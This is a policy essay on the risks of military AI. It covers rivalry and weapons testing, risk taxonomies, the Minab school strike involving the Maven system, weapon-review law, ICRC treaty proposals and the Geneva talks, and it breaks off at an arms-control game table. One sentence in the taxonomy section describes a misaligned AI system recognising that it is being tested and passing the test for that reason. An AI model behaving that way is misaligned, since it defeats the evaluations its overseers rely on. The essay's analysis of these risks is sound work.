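But an army suffers directly from only some of its weapons' failures. If a drone cannot find tanks, the army will want to fix it. A drone that finds tanks very well but mistakes a warning shot for an attack once in 10,000 flights may still help win battles, and much of the harm from that mistake may fall on civilians or a neighbouring country. Rivalry is therefore more likely to weaken tests for rare accidents and harm to outsiders than tests of whether a weapon hits its target.

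### Too much trust, then too little

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who held a senior Pentagon post from 2022 to 2024, tries to explain how both arguments could be right at different times. People expect too much of a new technology, so they field it too soon and rely on it too heavily. Automation bias is worst at this stage. Accidents and disappointments then create a "trust gap", in which the technology keeps improving but people trust it less than they should. With enough experience, their expectations match what it can do, a stage Horowitz calls calibration.

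The trust gap can be dangerous because an army that distrusts a good warning algorithm might miss its help in recognising a false alarm. A little distrust can still be useful, since an officer who doubts an accurate system is more likely to check it. Horowitz expects the greatest danger while an algorithm is impressive enough for armies to deploy but still has serious faults. Faster progress could shorten that period, while slower progress could keep armies from deploying the system at all.

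The stages are a simplification, as Horowitz acknowledges, and some technologies skip the early hype. Frequent updates could also keep an army from reaching the last stage. If it replaces its models within 30 days of each new release, its staff will repeatedly have to learn the faults of a system that nobody has used for long. Experience with the old model will help only if the new one fails in similar ways.

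Horowitz also expects states to take more risks with AI when they are less confident in their second-strike capability. A state that fears losing its weapons or its leaders in a first strike might accept more risk of error in return for speed, whereas one that is sure it can retaliate has little reason to let an unreliable algorithm into its nuclear forces. On this reasoning, North Korea and perhaps Pakistan would be more tempted by automation than the United States. Russia's interest in Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone, might reflect the weakness of its conventional forces compared with America's.

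This theory is about nuclear forces, so it does not conflict with the American rush to adopt AI elsewhere. The public text of the January strategy never mentions nuclear weapons. But the theory suggests how one state's successful AI could make another's less safe. If accurate tracking makes a rival doubt that its missiles would survive, the rival may automate its warning or launch systems before they are reliable.

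### What evidence would decide the matter?

Horowitz considers it too early to make even a weak empirical claim about how AI will affect nuclear stability. For other military systems, the most useful evidence would be records of which tests armies waived, why they waived them and how often the systems later failed. Any comparison would have to be between similar systems, since officials may grant waivers mostly to simple software that was unlikely to fail anyway. If systems with waivers failed more often than those without, and officials had justified the waivers by pointing to rivals, that would be strong evidence that rivalry makes military AI less safe. If they failed no more often, the waived tests were probably unnecessary.

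Researchers would also have to separate the effects of rivalry from those of war. A country under attack may field untested drones to avoid defeat, even if it has never competed with anyone over AI. A better test would be whether armies at peace shorten their trials of AI systems after a rival announces a breakthrough.

An experiment would be quicker. Researchers could describe the same AI system, with the same failure rate, to several hundred officers and tell half of them, chosen at random, that a rival had already fielded something similar. If that half were more willing to deploy the system, rivalry would be the cause. Lin-Greenberg used this method to study drones. The proposed experiment would measure what officers say they would do, which may differ from what a procurement office does over several years.

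Horowitz's prediction about second-strike forces will be harder to test because few states have nuclear weapons. If North Korea automated its launch system first, the reason might be its fear of a first strike. But the reason might also be its autocratic government, since Horowitz expects such governments to take more risks with AI because they distrust their own soldiers.

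## Can the two kinds of risk be separated in practice?

If rivalry leads armies to field unreliable systems, and an unreliable system can start a war between rivals, it may be impossible to address one kind of risk without addressing the other. Some writers still separate the two because different dangers need different remedies. Others object that most serious harms combine error, intent and incentives, so any such division is misleading. Still others look for structural causes behind both.

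### Sorting dangers by remedy

Google DeepMind sorts the dangers of advanced AI into four areas and says it does so to group those that call for similar remedies. *Risk Areas*, an online summary of the company's report, sets them out as follows.

| Area | What happens | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user tells the system to do harm, against the developer's wishes | Security, limits on access, monitoring |
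| Misalignment | The system knowingly acts against the developer's intentions | Better training and oversight, backed by monitoring and access controls |
| Mistakes | The system does harm without recognising it | Testing, verification, backup systems |
| Structural risk | People, organisations or AI systems interact harmfully and no single one is at fault | Wider changes in society, beyond what developers can do |

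Misalignment and mistakes are both system-behaviour risks, but an army would have to look for them in different ways. A drone that confuses school buses with army lorries will probably do so on the test range too, if the test includes buses, but a misaligned system might pass if it recognised that it was being tested.

The scheme suits civilian AI better than weapons. It relies on ordinary safety engineering to deal with mistakes because it assumes nobody is trying to cause them, but in a war the enemy will try to. Like the older division into accidents and misuse, it also does not clearly cover a leader who starts a war with a weapon that works as intended.

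*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* describes each danger along seven dimensions instead of assigning it to a single category. One is intent. Another, competency, separates AI that succeeds at something people don't want from AI that fails at something they do. This is close to asking whether a danger would remain if the system never erred. The other five are whether a human or an AI causes the harm, whether one agent or several are involved, whether the causes form a simple chain or feed back on one another, whether outsiders suffer, and whether the harm is first-order or second-order.

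A second-order harm is an unintended consequence of an earlier effect. For example, if automation causes mass unemployment, the political unrest that follows is a second-order harm. The paper classifies geopolitical risk as second-order. By the same logic, if a border robot shoots a guard and this starts a war, the guard's death is first-order and the war is second-order. The label refers only to the order of events, so a second-order harm can be much larger than the first-order harm before it. The war in this example could kill a million people.

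The paper recommends different remedies for each dimension, so a mixed case can call for more than one kind. For unintended harm, it recommends analysing the causes of failures and improving accountability, and for harm from capable systems, measuring what they can do. An army whose missile tracker is accurate but occasionally faulty would need both kinds of remedy.

These two schemes are largely theoretical. Hoffmann (2025) instead built the six categories in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* from more than 200 real cases in a public database of AI incidents, then checked them against another 200 chosen at random. Three cover intended harm (systems designed to do harm, misuse, and attacks on AI systems), and three cover unintended harm (AI failures, failures of human oversight, and harm that arises from using a system in a particular setting). The split helps identify whose behaviour a remedy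 has to change. For instance, better testing can reduce AI failures but does little to correct poor human supervision.

Hoffmann classifies military targeting software as "harm by design" because it does harm even when nothing malfunctions and nobody misuses it. But Hoffmann accepts that intent is a spectrum, with negligence and recklessness in the middle, and that several mechanisms can operate at once. A system designed for harm can also fail and do more harm than anyone wanted. Outsiders can rarely see how developers and users made their decisions, so Hoffmann counts unclear cases as unintentional. That rule is reasonable for classifying cases in a database but would be a poor way to decide intent in an inquiry into a particular death.

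### The quarrel over the word "accident"

In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, part of a debate about human extinction, Krueger (2023) objected that calling a disaster an accident makes it sound unpredictable. Krueger added in the discussion that followed that "a known side-effect is not an accident." Krueger thinks the danger is painfully obvious and that developers have not taken it seriously enough.

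Several readers thought Krueger had misunderstood the word "accident". Rohin Shah pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Steven Byrnes added that President Carter's commission on the accident at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear power station, assigned plenty of blame. Shah thought "structural" was more likely to let people off, because it suggests that no particular person or company did wrong. Krueger conceded the point, but worried that without the structural view people would only ask developers to be more careful and overlook the incentives to be less careful.

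Byrnes also defended the distinction itself, arguing that many newcomers who hear that AI might kill everyone assume somebody would have to want this. A term for disasters that nobody wanted corrects this assumption. Rob Bensinger proposed a rule for mixed cases. Under it, if someone tries to use AI to become a dictator and loses control of it, the result is an accident, because what they wanted no longer matters.

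Bensinger's rule works when control fails completely, but it is less helpful for a weapon that mostly works. Suppose an army fields a drone that it knows will misidentify one target in 100. Nobody intends any particular mistake, so each one is a system-behaviour risk. But the army chose to accept a predictable number of them, and a commander could reverse that choice without changing any code. Krueger is right that the word "accident" tends to hide such choices. The army would still need to know whether its drone misidentified a lorry or correctly identified a lorry it should not have attacked, because only the first problem is for its engineers to fix.

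### Structural causes behind both

*Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) takes a structural view much like Zwetsloot and Dafoe's and sorts structural risks into three connected categories: antecedent structural causes, antecedent AI system causes, and harmful feedback loops.

In a military setting, a rivalry that leads an army to skip tests would be an antecedent structural cause. An accurate missile tracker would be an antecedent AI system cause, because the technology comes first and changes what both sides fear. The two can combine in a feedback loop: the tracker frightens a rival into automating its early-warning system too soon, the new system gives false alarms, and these frighten the first state into building a better tracker.

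Even if structural causes lie behind both kinds of risk, the deeper cause is not always the better target. Hostility between nuclear powers can last for decades, while engineers might correct a faulty image classifier in a few months. Kilian recommends studying structural risks through scenarios, simulation and foresight exercises. These methods can reveal unnoticed feedback loops, but they cannot easily measure how much each part of a loop contributes to the danger.

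### Dividing the blame for a war

Even with perfect measurements, nobody could neatly divide the risk of war between system behaviour and great-power rivalry. Suppose that in a tense year between two nuclear-armed states, the probability that a military AI system malfunctions in a way the other side notices is 0.2, and the probability that such a malfunction escalates into war is 0.25. The probability of war by this route is then 0.2 × 0.25, or 0.05. The states might also go to war without any malfunction, perhaps because one fears an attack on its missiles. This adds about 0.03, for a total of about 0.08.

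In a calm year malfunctions are just as common, but each has only a 0.01 chance of escalating, and the second route vanishes.

| | With malfunctions | Without malfunctions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tense year** | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| **Calm year** | 0.002 | 0 |

Ending malfunctions in the tense year would cut the risk of war from 0.08 to 0.03, a fall of 62.5 per cent. Ending the tension instead would cut it to 0.002, a fall of 97.5 per cent. These percentages add up to 160, so they cannot be the shares of the risk due to each cause.

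The two figures add up to more than 100 per cent because most of the risk requires both a malfunction and tension. That part is 0.2 × (0.25 − 0.01) = 0.048, or 60 per cent of the total. Either remedy alone would remove it, so adding the figures counts it twice.

An analyst could make the shares add up by averaging over the order in which the two causes are removed. Ending malfunctions removes 0.05 if states do it first, but only 0.002 if they have already ended the tension. Averaging the two figures attributes 32.5 per cent of the risk to malfunctions and 67.5 per cent to tension. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value and use it to divide the proceeds of joint work. It is a convention for dividing a total, and neither percentage predicts what would happen if a government adopted one of the remedies.

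A government choosing between remedies needs to know how far each available remedy would reduce the risk, and it can work this out without knowing each cause's share. Nobody can end all malfunctions or all tension, so suppose better testing could halve the malfunctions, while talks could lower the chance of escalation from 0.25 to 0.2 and the second route's risk from 0.03 to 0.025. Testing would bring the overall risk down to 0.055 and talks would bring it down to 0.065, so testing is the better choice in this case, although tension is the bigger cause by both of the measures above.

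These estimates could be wrong if a remedy for one factor also changes another. As with the jammed radar, greater reliability can make each incident look more deliberate. If halving the malfunctions also raised each one's chance of escalation from 0.25 to 0.4, the risk would fall only to 0.07, and talks would be the better choice. Governments can still compare remedies, but they have to estimate how each one changes the other numbers too.

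### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the toll at 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Airwars (2026), which records civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, and Iranian state media have given higher figures.

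American forces were using the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield. It also identified which unit was best placed to strike each target and generated plans of attack. O'Connor reports that the two allies struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours with Maven's help.

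The evidence that the missiles were American is strong. A person briefed on a preliminary American assessment told CBS News that the United States was "likely" responsible but had not intentionally targeted the school. By June, according to Airwars, the American government had said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a nearby Iranian Revolutionary Guard base.

In September a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. It concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact and was not hit by a stray missile or an attack next door (Gulf News, *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*). This need not contradict the American assessment, because planners could have deliberately aimed at the building while wrongly believing it was military. The mission found that the United States had acted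 recklessly and called the failure to identify the school "beyond mere negligence" (quoted in Anzalone 2026, *UN Report*). The US State Department said it gave the findings no credibility.

Accounts of what went wrong before the launch are less certain, because most come from unnamed officials. The best-supported claim is that the intelligence was out of date. 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American press reports, says that the site had once been military but that commercial satellite images from 2018 already showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, drawing on the Los Angeles Times, also reports that the note was missed and that the systems were not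 connected.

According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to recheck old intelligence, and that staff disregarded repeated warnings for the sake of "expediency".

The reports of over-reliance on AI concern US Central Command, which ran the operation. According to Bloomberg's sources, as summarised in EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Maven had included the site among its recommended targets and some staff trusted its recommendations too much. American officials quoted by 凤凰网 said that some had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Palantir's spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in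 the intelligence, which leaves open whether staff relied too heavily on the software.

The accounts are hard to reconcile. If alerts were on the screen, the software gave the right warning and staff ignored it. But if staff waited for a warning that Maven was never designed to give, they misunderstood the software. Both could be true if the alerts appeared in a different program, or if different people made the two mistakes.

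Claude's role is even less clear. The Decoder reports that Claude, used within Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that Claude does not directly create targets but helps to identify points of interest. Neither account establishes that Claude had anything to do with the school.

The Pentagon's findings might resolve some of this. Central Command received them in April, an official said in a CNN story carried by KEYT, but wanted to look further because the failures went back years and had several layers. Bloomberg reported in October that senior officials planned to withhold the findings until after the midterm elections on 3 November. As of 26 November, the Pentagon had not published the findings.

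### Did the system err?

Whether the deaths would have happened if the system had never erred depends on what counts as the system. Former officials told O'Connor that AI-supported systems in the war largely performed as programmed. Maven's software may have worked correctly on a false record, in which case the deaths would have happened without any software malfunction. But if the system also includes the databases and the staff who used them, it failed, because its users did not want to hit a school.

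The second test question, whether the danger would remain if the states were not rivals, is easier to answer. Without hostility between the United States and Iran, there would have been no strike. But the two were already at war, nobody mistook the strike for the start of one, and Iran is not a great power. Minab therefore tests how well people can attribute an error, but it provides no evidence about whether AI makes war between great powers more likely.

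Some observers do not blame AI at all. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) cites earlier American strikes in Afghanistan, including one that hit a medical facility in 2015 and killed at least 42 people, and another that killed ten civilians, seven of them children, in 2021. Armies made this kind of mistake before they used AI to choose targets on such a scale.

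AI could still have made the mistake more likely. Bloomberg reported that Maven cut the time spent on lists of proposed targets from hours to minutes, and Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to check each target. Suppose, with invented figures, that analysts used to approve 50 targets a day and got 1 per cent of them wrong. With AI they approve 1,000 a day and get 0.5 per cent wrong. Their error rate has halved, but they now make five mistakes a day instead of one every two days. Better software would reduce that number, and so would a commander who ordered fewer strikes.

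The problem of overlapping causes appears here too. If the reports are right, the children might have lived if the analyst's note had reached the main database, if staff had rechecked the old intelligence, if Maven had flagged it, or if the military's civilian-harm specialists had assessed the site. Bloomberg reported that the specialists did not assess it, partly because of staff cuts. Any one of these steps might have been enough, so each omission could look like the whole cause of the disaster.

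### Before and after an incident

This overlap helps engineers and commanders who want to prevent the next such strike, because they can choose whichever correction is quickest. They could plant out-of-date records in a training exercise and count how many reached the final list of targets. If the software passed old records on without a warning, they could add a warning. If it gave warnings and staff dismissed them, they could change the training or require a second signature. They would not have to settle who was to blame for Minab, and they could run the exercise whether or not their country had a rival. At this stage, they can usefully separate faults in the system from the dangers of using it.

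A court or public inquiry has a harder task because it must explain a single event that nobody can rerun. Calling the strike a software failure draws attention to Palantir, calling it human error draws attention to Central Command, and a structural explanation draws attention to years of poor record-keeping and the officials who cut the specialist staff. Each party benefits from an explanation that focuses on someone else. Responsibility also depends on matters the two test questions leave out, such as who knew the record was old, who had the authority to stop the strike and how much care the law required of them. Several people can each be fully responsible for the same deaths, so a finding against a commander need not excuse a contractor.

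Records of many strikes would allow firmer conclusions than any single case, and researchers could use them to estimate how much a better database or a slower pace would help. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that armies cannot know whether their tools make things better or worse unless they assess the effects of AI-assisted operations.

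## Which rules suit risks from system behaviour?

A government can check its own weapons for dangerous faults without waiting for a rival to do the same, and international law requires one kind of check. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, requires any member state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. For example, a weapon that soldiers cannot direct at a military target is illegal, because it would strike civilians and soldiers alike.

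A military lawyer reviewing an artillery shell needs to know its accuracy and how far its fragments fly. If the weapon is a drone that picks its own targets, the lawyer also needs to know how it will behave after launch. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) explains that reviewers must be able to anticipate this behaviour in the conditions where the army expects to use the weapon. A careful review can therefore catch distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a system was trained for and those it is used in, before the army buys the weapon.

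The ICRC adds that a state must review a weapon again if machine learning changes how it selects or attacks targets. This rule addresses systems that get worse after passing their tests, but it is hard to follow when software changes often. Suppose a review takes four months and the manufacturer updates a drone's target recognition every two months. By the time the lawyers approve one version, two newer ones exist, and the army has to use either old software or software that nobody has reviewed.

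Each state reviews its own weapons and does not have to publish the results. The ICRC also notes that states disagree about what existing law requires of autonomous weapons, so two honest reviewers could reach opposite conclusions about the same drone. The United States never ratified the protocol, and its armed forces carry out legal reviews under their own policy.

### American and British rules

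The best-known national policy is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. One stated purpose of the revised version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), is to minimise the probability and consequences of failures. Weapons must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Testers must try the weapons in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, which should reveal some of the faults that an enemy could exploit. Unless an exemption applies, senior officials must also review autonomous weapons before development and again before deployment, which gives people outside a project two chances to stop it.

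Breaking Defense reports that one exemption covers operator-supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles and target equipment rather than people. The drone analyst Zachary Kallenborn said this made it easier to develop an armed robot dog. The exemption is reasonable if the main concern is casualties, but less so in disputed waters, where a robot boat that shot down a neighbour's drone could start a crisis even though it destroyed only equipment.

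Simmons-Edler and colleagues point out that the directive calls for a new review after a substantial update but does not define "substantial" or specify how often testers should re-evaluate a model that keeps learning. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should include the software that combines sensor data and selects targets, as well as the drone that fires. Outsiders cannot easily judge how strict the reviews are in practice, because the Pentagon has disclosed little about which weapons go through them, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

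On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the early September deadline. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks that a rapid update could pose to American troops and their allies. Gallego asked how the Pentagon would limit those risks if the new version shortened testing or left commanders and operators less able to use their judgment.

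Annual reviews could improve the directive, since it has gaps and the technology changes quickly. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues for updating the definitions without rewriting them. But Hegseth's push for speed in his January strategy gave Gallego reason for concern.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues consider Britain's 2024 guidance on military AI a stronger foundation than the American directive because it proposes third-party audits, operator certification, and a ban on delegating certain decisions to machines. Certifying operators matters because automation bias arises when people use a machine, so testing the machine alone will miss it. Outside auditors have less reason than the army or the manufacturer to overlook a fault. However, the guidance is not binding, and it does not say how to validate a model that adapts in use.

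### What the Red Cross would prohibit

The ICRC considers national reviews necessary but insufficient, so it wants a new treaty banning two kinds of autonomous weapon: unpredictable weapons, whose users cannot understand, predict and explain how they work and what they will do, and weapons that target people directly. A soldier can surrender or fall wounded seconds before a strike, and a sensor may not recognise the change, whereas a warship remains a military target. The second ban covers only weapons aimed at people, so it would still allow an autonomous attack on a tank with a crew inside.

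The treaty would restrict all other autonomous weapons. Armies could use them only against objects that are military by nature, such as radars and warships, and only where no civilians are present. The treaty would also limit how long and over what area each weapon operates, and how many attacks it makes. A person would have to be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off. Where that is not feasible, the weapon would have to destroy or disable itself.

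These limits can prevent mistakes even if the software does not improve. Suppose a drone mistakes one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a missile launcher. If it flies over a desert track for ten minutes and sees two civilian vehicles, the chance that it mistakes at least one for a launcher is about 0.2 per cent. If it circles a town for six hours and sees 3,000, and its mistakes are independent, the chance is 1 − 0.999^3000, or about 95 per cent.

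The scope of the ban on unpredictable weapons would depend on how strictly states read it. The ICRC names weapons that use machine learning as likely examples. Since nobody can fully explain a neural network's decisions, a strict reading could rule out almost all learned target recognition, even systems that make fewer mistakes than older software. A looser reading might cover only weapons that keep learning after they are activated.

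Simmons-Edler and colleagues would prioritise testing performance in realistic conditions over interpretability, because researchers have no standard way to measure how well people understand a complex model. Their approach is easier to apply, but a performance test covers only the conditions its designers anticipated. The two approaches could work together, with tests establishing the conditions in which a weapon is reliable and the Red Cross's limits restricting its use to those conditions.

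The ICRC also argues for acting early. States renounced certain exploding bullets in 1868 and banned blinding lasers in the 1990s, before any army had used either in war, and both bans succeeded. States restricted landmines in 1980 and tightened the rules in 1996, but did not agree to ban anti-personnel mines until 1997, by which time many armies relied on them. Autonomous weapons now look more like landmines than lasers, because armies already use them in combat. The laser precedent best fits weapons that nobody has yet fielded, such as large swarms that choose human targets.

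### Judging a system by its behaviour

The ICRC's paper leaves out decision-support systems. Simmons-Edler and colleagues would cover some of them, because a system that only recommends targets can still cause a wrongful attack. They propose extra oversight for systems that meet two criteria. First, the system needs machine learning or similar AI methods to function, and these methods bring risks such as misidentifying targets, escalating unpredictably or performing worse in unfamiliar places. Second, at least one of its AI capabilities helps decide on the use of lethal force, or gives advice about it, with some degree of autonomy. The criteria apply whether or not a person oversees the system.

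They prefer these criteria to labels such as "fully autonomous" because a label can exclude nearly every system in use. In 2018 China told the UN talks that its definition of an unacceptable autonomous weapon included being impossible to stop once started and being able to learn to exceed human expectations. Few armies would want a weapon they could not stop, so a ban on weapons that meet that definition would require hardly any of them to change their plans. Some weapons also don't fit a single label. Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that some loitering munitions, which circle over an area before attacking, can switch between waiting for a person's approval and attacking on their own.

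The two criteria and the Red Cross's definition give different results for three familiar kinds of system:

| System | Needs machine learning? | Helps to decide on lethal force? | Extra oversight under the two criteria? | Autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar-seeking munition, such as the early Harpy | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Drone with learned target recognition | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if it attacks without further human action |
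| Planning chatbot | Yes | Only if it advises on attacks | Only if it advises on attacks | No |

The Harpy is predictable. It could still hit a radar beside a hospital, but commanders can foresee that danger, and the law of war already requires them to consider it. The drone needs more scrutiny because it may fail in places where its makers never tested it, whether or not an operator approves each shot.

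The chatbot is the hardest case because its classification depends on what people ask it. An officer might use the same chatbot to schedule fuel deliveries and to choose which bridge to bomb. An army would have to put every such chatbot through the stricter process or prohibit its use for questions about targets. It is also unclear whether the phrase "some degree of autonomy" covers a program that only answers questions.

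Simmons-Edler and colleagues say Project Maven also meets their criteria. But extra oversight of Maven might not have prevented the strike on the school in Minab. An outdated record reportedly led to the strike, and a test of how well software recognises buildings would not have revealed that the record was outdated.

### Shared tests and two bans

Simmons-Edler and colleagues want international validation standards for systems that meet the criteria. Validation means checking that a system does its job well enough in the conditions where an army will use it. The standards would set benchmarks for particular tasks and minimum performance in unfamiliar settings. Armies would also have to document faults that appear only after deployment. Each government's own staff would test its systems, so it would not have to reveal sensitive details.

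Simmons-Edler and colleagues would have a voluntary group of states write the standards and keep revising them. They prefer this to a fixed treaty because the technology changes quickly, and they hope that a say in the standards will persuade states to join. They also suggest that the group could coordinate audits and verify compliance. This would be difficult if states tested their systems in secret, because the other members would have to trust a state that said its drones had passed. The standards would still help an army that wanted to find faults in its own systems.

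Simmons-Edler and colleagues would ban AI systems from making nuclear launch decisions, even under human oversight, and would require states to either ban or tightly restrict AI advice on nuclear strategy. They reject the argument that automation could strengthen deterrence, which they consider an extremely dangerous argument.

The other ban would cover "AI generals", systems that issue battlefield orders to human soldiers. Simmons-Edler and colleagues worry that people trust fluent and authoritative machines too readily, and that an officer might hesitate to challenge one. The ban would be simple to apply to a machine that sends orders directly to a platoon, but harder to apply to software that drafts 200 orders an hour for a colonel to sign. The colonel would formally be in command, but would have only 18 seconds for each order. A ban that allowed any order signed by a human would miss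 much of the danger, so it would also need a rule about how much time and information the colonel must have.

### The talks in Geneva

Since 2014, states have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a single government can block a decision.

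In September 2026 the convention's expert group adopted a report on autonomous weapons, which Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) describes as heavily watered down. In November the convention's members met in Geneva for a review conference, where a clear majority initially backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Stop Killer Robots counts 98 states as supporters of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*), but Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) notes that some of the 98 are only open to negotiating one.

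According to Løvold, the supporters gave up phrase after phrase during the week to win over Russia and the United States. At about 2 a.m. on the final day, the draft still called on states to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by 3:30 both had been removed. Under the final text, the expert group is to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. States will decide afterwards whether it should be binding.

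Jurist reports that the United States favoured voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already governs these weapons. The Swiss ambassador who presided called the outcome a "significant step forward". The Red Cross regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate binding rules.

The change from "negotiate" to "elaborate" probably matters less than the consensus rule, which would have let either country block a treaty in 2028 even under a mandate to negotiate. Dropping "prohibitions and restrictions" may matter more, because the expert group now has no instruction to ban or limit anything.

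Løvold concludes that states that want legal rules will have to pursue them elsewhere. One possibility is the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority vote. In 2024, 166 states voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons and three, including Russia, voted against. The United States supported that resolution but opposed its successor in 2025. Such resolutions are not binding, but willing states could draft their own treaty, as supporters of the landmine ban did in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined that ban.

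### Voluntary declarations and the European exclusion

Governments have agreed more readily on voluntary commitments than on law. In 2023 the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which more than 50 states have endorsed, though China and Russia have not. States that endorse it say they will review weapons for legality, test systems throughout their working lives, train staff to recognise automation bias, and make sure they can switch off a system that starts to behave in unintended ways. These measures address most of the common failures of military AI, but the declaration has no legal force and nobody checks whether states comply.

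The summits on responsible military AI have lost support. About 60 countries endorsed the blueprint from the 2024 summit in Seoul. At the next summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final declaration. The United States and China did not sign. Signing committed a country to little, so the low number suggests that governments have become warier of even voluntary limits.

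The European Union's AI Act is binding, but it excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public body or a private company runs them. The EU's treaties leave national security to member states, and the legislators considered international law a more suitable framework for lethal force. If a company sells the same image-recognition model to a hospital and an army, the Act can apply to the hospital's version but not to the army's. After the Geneva conference, there is still no international treaty specifically on autonomous weapons to fill that gap.

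### What a state can gain by acting alone

A state benefits from testing its own weapons even without a treaty. Suppose an army can buy 1,000 untested drones, 60 per cent of which would hit the right target. For the same money, it could buy and test 900 drones, 85 per cent of which would hit the right target. Testing would give it 765 hits instead of 600. The army would gain these extra hits whatever its rival did, so it would not need to inspect the rival's drones.

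Allies also benefit. Better testing of the Patriot's target classification might have saved the crew of the British Tornado in 2003, and Gallego's letter about the directive mentions risks to allies and partners as well as to American troops. An army that has carefully recorded how its drones fail can also investigate a border incident more quickly.

Other rules make the army less effective and mainly benefit outsiders. Suppose the same army also requires an operator to confirm every target, and the enemy's jamming cuts the radio link to a third of the drones. The army would get 510 hits instead of 765. Civilians might be much safer, but a government that expected to be invaded would find the rule hard to keep. Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that policymakers may resist regulating alone for fear of losing a strategic advantage. Policymakers have little reason to fear this from tests that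 make weapons more effective, but more reason to fear it from limits on speed, autonomy or the choice of targets.

Rivalry can even lead states to abandon a ban they have already accepted. The ICRC observes that military powers are reluctant to give up anti-personnel mines before their potential adversaries do. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland had given them up, but announced in 2025 that they would leave the mine-ban treaty because they feared Russia. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people could come under the same pressure, especially in countries with long borders and few soldiers.

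The Pentagon's directive makes some allowance for such pressure by letting the deputy secretary of defence waive the senior review, though not the legal review, when there is an urgent military need. A waiver lets an army respond to an emergency without abandoning the whole policy. But if officials see a long competition with China as a permanent emergency, they could use waivers routinely.

### Where full compliance would still leave danger

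If every state followed all these rules, autonomous weapons would seldom attack unintended targets, and fewer crises would begin with a malfunction. But a state could still use accurate AI to track its rival's missile launchers. Tracking a launcher is not an attack, so the Red Cross's limits on autonomous weapons would not apply, and an accurate tracker would pass its tests.

The humanitarian limits could even direct autonomous weapons towards some of the most dangerous targets. To protect civilians, the ICRC would restrict these weapons to objects that are military by nature, in places without civilians. An early-warning radar on a remote coast and a missile submarine at sea both fit that description. Both also help assure a nuclear-armed state that it could detect an attack or retaliate after one.

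A radar-seeking munition that destroyed a state's early-warning radar would have behaved predictably and might have killed no civilians, but the state might still conclude that a nuclear strike was coming. A ban on AI in nuclear launch decisions would not affect the munition, because it would carry an ordinary explosive and follow simple rules. To rule out such an attack, rival states would have to agree not to attack each other's early-warning radars, however reliable their weapons were.

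## Can rival states limit military AI and check compliance?

A state benefits from testing its own weapons even if its rival does not test any, but it may gain very little from no longer tracking its rival's missiles unless the rival also stops. If it stops alone, it gives up an advantage while its own missiles remain exposed, so it still has a reason to fire them early in a crisis. Proposals to reduce strategic-use risk therefore often involve arms control, or agreed limits on possessing, deploying or using weapons. They also need verification, a way for each party to check that the others comply.

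A simple game shows why. Two states each decide whether to build an AI network that can track the other's missile submarines. The scores are invented and show how good each outcome is for each state.

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A scores 3, B scores 3 | A scores 0, B scores 4 |
| **A builds** | A scores 4, B scores 0 | A scores 1, B scores 1 |

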